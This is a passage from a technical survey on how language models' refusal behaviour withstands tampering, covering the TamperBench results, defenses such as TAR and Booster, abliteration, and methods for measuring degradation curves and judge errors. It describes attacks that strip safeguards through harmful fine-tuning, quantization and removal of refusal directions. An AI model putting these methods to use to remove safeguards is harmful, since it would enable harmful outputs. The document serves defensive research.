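Other defenses try to make refusal survive further training. During safety training, TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that its safeguards withstand it. Booster simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to respond less to it. Such methods can work by making the existing mechanism harder to train away, without creating backups.

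*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how long these protections last by subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning on harmful or harmless data. A scorer rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they were compliant, specific and convincing. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes models that seem harmful but are too damaged to be of much use.

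In every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including ReFAT, latent adversarial training and TAR. Hossain and colleagues found that these defenses generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model's exam score was about 18 percent before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from failing to follow the answer format.

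The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to three models. With Booster and three other defenses, the average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two more defenses lowered the Llama models' exam scores to between 7 and 9 percent, which is about the level of guessing, yet harmfulness after tampering was still 0.70 or higher.

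TamperBench doesn't include attention-head dropout or fail-closed alignment. The closest method it tested is ReFAT, whose failure suggests that a model can withstand the removal of a direction and still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Backups help when damage disables one mechanism and leaves another intact, but fine-tuning can weaken every mechanism that still produces refusals. It can also build a way around them all, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze Llama's lower layers.

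Like freezing layers, some defenses seem to help only when the harmful training is light. Hossain and colleagues weakened one fine-tuning attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2 percent harmful examples, and tuned the settings of two defenses against it. Booster lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and a version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every combination still scored at least 0.82.

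Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report defenses that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. When other researchers tested the defenses, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

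## How to measure degradation and redundancy

Most of the experiments described so far measured refusals at a few widely spaced doses, often with about 100 prompts. To find out whether a particular model loses its safe behavior gradually or suddenly, researchers need more closely spaced doses, several scores at each dose, and checks on the scores.

### What to measure at each dose

A first pass with widely spaced doses shows roughly where refusals begin to fall, and most doses in a second pass can then be chosen from that region. The unit of dose should allow small steps, so for quantization, the size of the rounding step is a better unit than the number of bits.

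Four measurements are needed at every dose:

- The replies to harmful requests, sorted into refusals, harmful answers and everything else, including gibberish.
- The refusal margin on the same requests, for example the log-probability of openings that refuse minus that of openings that comply.
- The refusal rate on harmless requests, including some that look suspicious.
- The score on an ordinary test of ability.

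Margins measured on the intact model can't replace margins measured at each dose. In the small decision model that Khan and Tiwari compressed, the original margins explained nearly all the variation in the new ones at 8 bits, but only 39 percent at 3 bits. The original margins still help identify which prompts are at risk. Kaya cites a 2026 study by Razan and Shivam in which 4-bit rounding broke the refusals that had the smallest margins in the original model. A simple noise model predicted fewer broken refusals than actually occurred.

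The intact model has to refuse most of the harmful requests, because otherwise damage can't lower its refusal rate much. Lee and colleagues left out one Mistral model because it refused only 16 to 18 percent of them before any damage. But a test with only blatant requests tends to produce a sudden collapse in refusals, so blatant and borderline requests need separate curves of refusal rate against damage.

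The experiment should include both untargeted and targeted damage, each with a control. For targeted damage, the control is the same amount of damage elsewhere in the model. When Lee and colleagues froze layers, for example, they also froze the same number at the other end of the network. For fine-tuning, the control can be training the model on its own answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did this with a small Llama model and harmless questions. The model ended up much less harmful than when they trained it on other people's answers to the same questions, so most of the damage came from the new content rather than the training process.

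Testing twelve doses of each of two kinds of damage, with five random seeds, 400 harmful prompts and 400 harmless ones, requires 96,000 replies. That is manageable for a small model, and Lee and colleagues scored almost as many.

### Summarizing a curve

The doses at which the model has lost 10, 50 and 90 percent of its original refusals (D10, D50 and D90) describe most of a curve. D10 is the tolerance, defined at a 10 percent loss, and D90 − D10 is the transition width. These figures measure tolerance and width separately, whereas an average over doses, such as VISAGE, combines them.

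The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe a model damaged by random changes to its weights. The dose is the size of the change as a percentage of each layer's norm.

| Dose | Harmful requests refused | Answered harmfully | Median margin | Harmless requests refused | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 3.5 | 6% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 3.1 | 6% | 62% |
| 8 | 94% | 5% | 2.3 | 7% | 61% |
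| 10 | 87% | 11% | 1.7 | 7% | 61% |
| 12 | 68% | 26% | 0.7 | 8% | 60% |
| 14 | 37% | 50% | −0.5 | 7% | 58% |
| 16 | 14% | 58% | −1.6 | 5% | 52% |
| 18 | 5% | 31% | −2.4 | 3% | 37% |

The intact model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, so D10 is the dose at which the damaged model refuses 89.1 percent. Linear interpolation between the measurements at doses 8 and 10 gives a D10 of 9.4. The same method gives a D50 of 13.2 and a D90 of 16.9, so the transition width, D90 minus D10, is 7.5.

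The margin is the earlier warning sign here. By dose 8, it has fallen by a third, while the refusal rate has fallen only 5 points.

Harmful answers become less common between doses 16 and 18, but only because the model is losing its general ability. Setting a limit on lost ability in advance keeps this drop from being mistaken for a recovery. If the limit is a loss of a tenth of the original exam score, as in TamperBench, this model reaches it at a dose of about 14.7. The model is still useful at D50 but not at D90, so its report should say that it did not lose 90 percent of its refusals within the limit.

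Suppose that targeted damage to the same invented model gives a D10 of 0.8, a D50 of 1.1 and a D90 of 1.5. The width is 0.7, less than a tenth of the width for random damage, but D90 is 1.9 times D10, compared with 1.8 times for random damage. The model tolerates far less targeted damage, but its refusals disappear no more suddenly in proportion to the dose. The ratio D90/D10 has no unit, which helps in comparing different kinds of damage. It is meaningful only on a scale where zero means no damage, so it doesn't work when the dose is measured in bits.

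### How many prompts and how many runs

A refusal rate measured on a sample of prompts is uncertain. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. If the model refuses a share p of n prompts, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 90 refusals in 100 prompts, it runs from about 83 to 94 percent. For 900 in 1,000, it runs from 88 to 92 percent.

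An interval of 83 to 94 percent is too wide to show where a sudden drop begins. In the invented example, an error of 6 points in either direction would put D10 between about 7 and 10.4. The curve is still fairly flat there, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the dose. The same error would only move D50 to between 12.8 and 13.6. D50 is therefore more reliable for comparing two models, although D10 matters more to someone deciding how far to compress one.

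Using the same prompts at every dose makes changes easier to detect. Suppose refusals fall from 90 to 82 out of 100 because nine prompts flip to compliance and one flips to refusal. If flips in the two directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. If the two totals came from separate sets of prompts, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time. Counting flips in both directions also captures new refusals, which ConditionalFlip leaves out.

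Failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. Kaya sets a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and treats any shift within it as negligible. To conclude that a model is unharmed, the whole confidence interval for the shift must fit within such a margin, which usually takes several hundred prompts.

Testing with more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of each model, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy of a Llama model with a billion weights fulfilled 73 percent of unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82 percent. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also varied more than repeated tests of the original. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned model rebuked the user in one reply and wrote xenophobic insults in another. With only one run per dose, a curve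 could easily show a bump or drop unrelated to the dose, so fine-tuning curves in particular need several seeds, and D10, D50 and D90 should be computed for each seed.

### Testing for functional redundancy

Neither a count of refusal directions or attention heads nor a measure of spread such as stable rank shows whether a model has backups, so the test has to remove mechanisms together:

1. Find the direction, or the group of heads or neurons, whose removal reduces refusal most.
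2. Remove it and measure refusal, over-refusal and ability on prompts that played no part in the search.
3. Search the damaged model from scratch for another mechanism, using more than one search method.
4. Remove everything found so far and repeat, until the model has lost its refusals or reached the limit on lost ability.

The number of mechanisms removed is then the dose, and D10, D50 and D90 can summarize this curve too. The experimenter also has to remove each mechanism alone to check that the model can do without it. Removing an equal number of random directions shows how much of the loss comes from general damage.

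The new search in step 3 can reveal that a model withstands only the removals it was trained on. Coalson and Hong found the remaining weakness in fail-closed Llama3-8B by searching the finished model again.

Damage designed with the defense in mind is an even harder test. Lee and colleagues repaired fine-tuned models by deleting the two strongest components of the change in weights, which brought refusal back to between 76 and 100 percent in four models. They then fine-tuned Llama to spread the change over more components, and the same repair did not restore any refusal.

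All of these tests should include harmless prompts. After one repair in the same study, the model refused 98 percent of harmful requests but also 66 percent of harmless ones.

### Do the backups fail on the same prompts?

Two mechanisms protect a model best when they fail on different prompts. To check this for mechanisms A and B, an experimenter can remove B and record which prompts A alone fails to refuse, then do the reverse. If A fails on a share p₁ of the prompts and B on a share p₂, both fail on:

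p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of failures. Suppose each fails on 20 percent of prompts. If the failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), both fail on 4 percent. At ρ = 0.5 it is 12 percent, and at ρ = 1 it is 20 percent, so the second mechanism adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. If they always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still one in ten, whereas with independent failures it would be one in ten billion.

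Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to safeguards placed around a model, such as filters and separate classifiers, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They warn that the formula holds only if both safeguards receive the same prompt. Defeating each one with a differently worded prompt on the same topic does not meet this condition.

A high correlation between safeguards is hard to interpret because some requests are harder to refuse than others. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62 in which requests succeeded, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Correcting for how hard each request is to refuse removed 71 percent of the association among pairs that didn't include the main classifier.

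For mechanisms inside a model, the intact refusal margin could measure difficulty, so that only prompts with similar margins are compared. This correction helps explain why two mechanisms fail together, but it doesn't make the joint failures less harmful, so the uncorrected figure is the one that matters for safety.

Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), researchers have since found the same with programs written by AI. In one study, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Two refusal mechanisms that a model learns from the same examples probably also tend to fail on the same inputs.

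The experimenter should also repeat the test under untargeted damage, which can disturb both mechanisms at once.

### Errors in scoring

Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests both by searching for standard refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, or 10.6 percent. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe although they contained no standard refusal phrase, and rated the other 736 unsafe although they did contain one.

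The disagreement between refusal-phrase matching and safety ratings varies across conditions. Among 1,800 replies from models fine-tuned with frozen layers, 535 were rated safe without matching a refusal phrase, compared with 131 for models fine-tuned without freezing. Only one of the 535 was degenerate text. If scoring errors vary with the dose in the same way, they can change the shape of a degradation curve as well as its height.

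Incoherent text is a problem for every method. A phrase search counts it as compliance unless it contains a refusal phrase, while a search for harmful content may count it as safe. Lee and colleagues accept a refusal as coherent only if the original model gives the text a perplexity below 50. Endlessly repetitive text can pass this test because it is easy to predict, so they also check how many of the three-word sequences in a reply are different. *SafeStart* (2026) uses a similar check and flags a reply if more than half of its three-word sequences are repeats. *SafeStart* also counts a reply as safe if the judge model's verdict is unreadable. That happened once in 213,816 verdicts, but in a study with many unreadable verdicts, the same rule would make a model look safer than it is.

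How often judge models make these errors depends on the text they grade. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people checked 300 replies, and both found that the judge had wrongly counted five as compliant and made no errors in the other direction. Of the 67 replies it had flagged as successful attacks, four were incoherent. Judges did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared them with human labels on 6,442 samples produced under adversarial attacks. On average they were only slightly better than chance, and they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the judges' training data, and a badly damaged model tends to produce such text too.

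*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges from different model families and found that they agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A second judge is therefore most useful on harmful requests. Human checks of a sample from every dose of damage are also useful, because a judge that works well on the intact model may not work on a damaged one.

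### Reading safety against capability

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. One dataset consists of multiple-choice science questions that the model answers with a single letter. After Qwen3-4B was trained on this dataset, its accuracy on such questions rose from 78 to 87 percent, but the share of its replies to unsafe requests that Llama Guard rated harmful rose from 27 to 49 percent.

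At least some of that rise is spurious. Models trained this way often answered unsafe requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the replies next to the safety score. Here perplexity rose along with the apparent harm, though it might not catch everything on its own.

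The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on school mathematics, it was less harmful than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and more harmful on another.

Comparing defenses without accounting for the model's ability is also misleading. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a fine-tuning update to preserve safety training, cut harmful replies from 10.8 to 6.0 percent in a one-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on science questions, but it also cut accuracy from 55 to 46 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning stopped at 46 percent accuracy might also have produced fewer harmful replies, so a fair comparison would first match the two methods on accuracy.

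A good capability score cannot replace a safety test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* found ten compressed model versions that kept acceptable quality even though their refusals had deteriorated, and a second judge confirmed all ten. Four kinds of probe on the models' activations failed to identify them.

### Errors from the software

Sometimes a model changes for reasons other than the damage under study. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions whose refusal direction had been deleted from the weights. The models had to predict whether stocks would rise or fall and state their confidence, a task unrelated to refusal.

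In a pilot, low-confidence predictions disappeared when the direction was deleted, which suggested that the deletion had removed the model's uncertainty. But the two versions had been quantized with different software. When Fafuła repeated the comparison without quantization, the result for Gemma reversed, with the share of low-confidence predictions rising from 16 to 30 percent. The altered models still used fewer words that express uncertainty, so part of the original finding held.

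The repeat had a second error. The altered Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła found this by comparing the exact tokens each version received, then discarded the results and reran the altered model with the right template.

An experiment on refusal could go wrong in the same way, since both quantization and the wording of a system prompt affect refusal. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the files and tokens of both versions before testing, and by running the intact model through every step except the damage.

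### What developers publish

Few developers of open-weight models report any tests of this kind. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a published test of safety under modification, which covered harmful fine-tuning. None of the documentation mentioned training to make safeguards resist tampering.

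The count dates from October 2025, and Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them. They also note that no standard procedure exists. Researchers measure attack effort in tokens, steps or computing power, which makes results hard to compare. Most work on resistance covers fine-tuning and neglects pruning and quantization.

The newer *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further, recommending that developers test a model before release under the full range of changes users could make, including fine-tuning, steering, pruning and quantization. It warns that current evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was one of the nine model families with no published test.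 It doesn't call for degradation curves, so a developer could follow it by testing each kind of change at a single dose, which wouldn't show how close the model is to losing its safe behavior.
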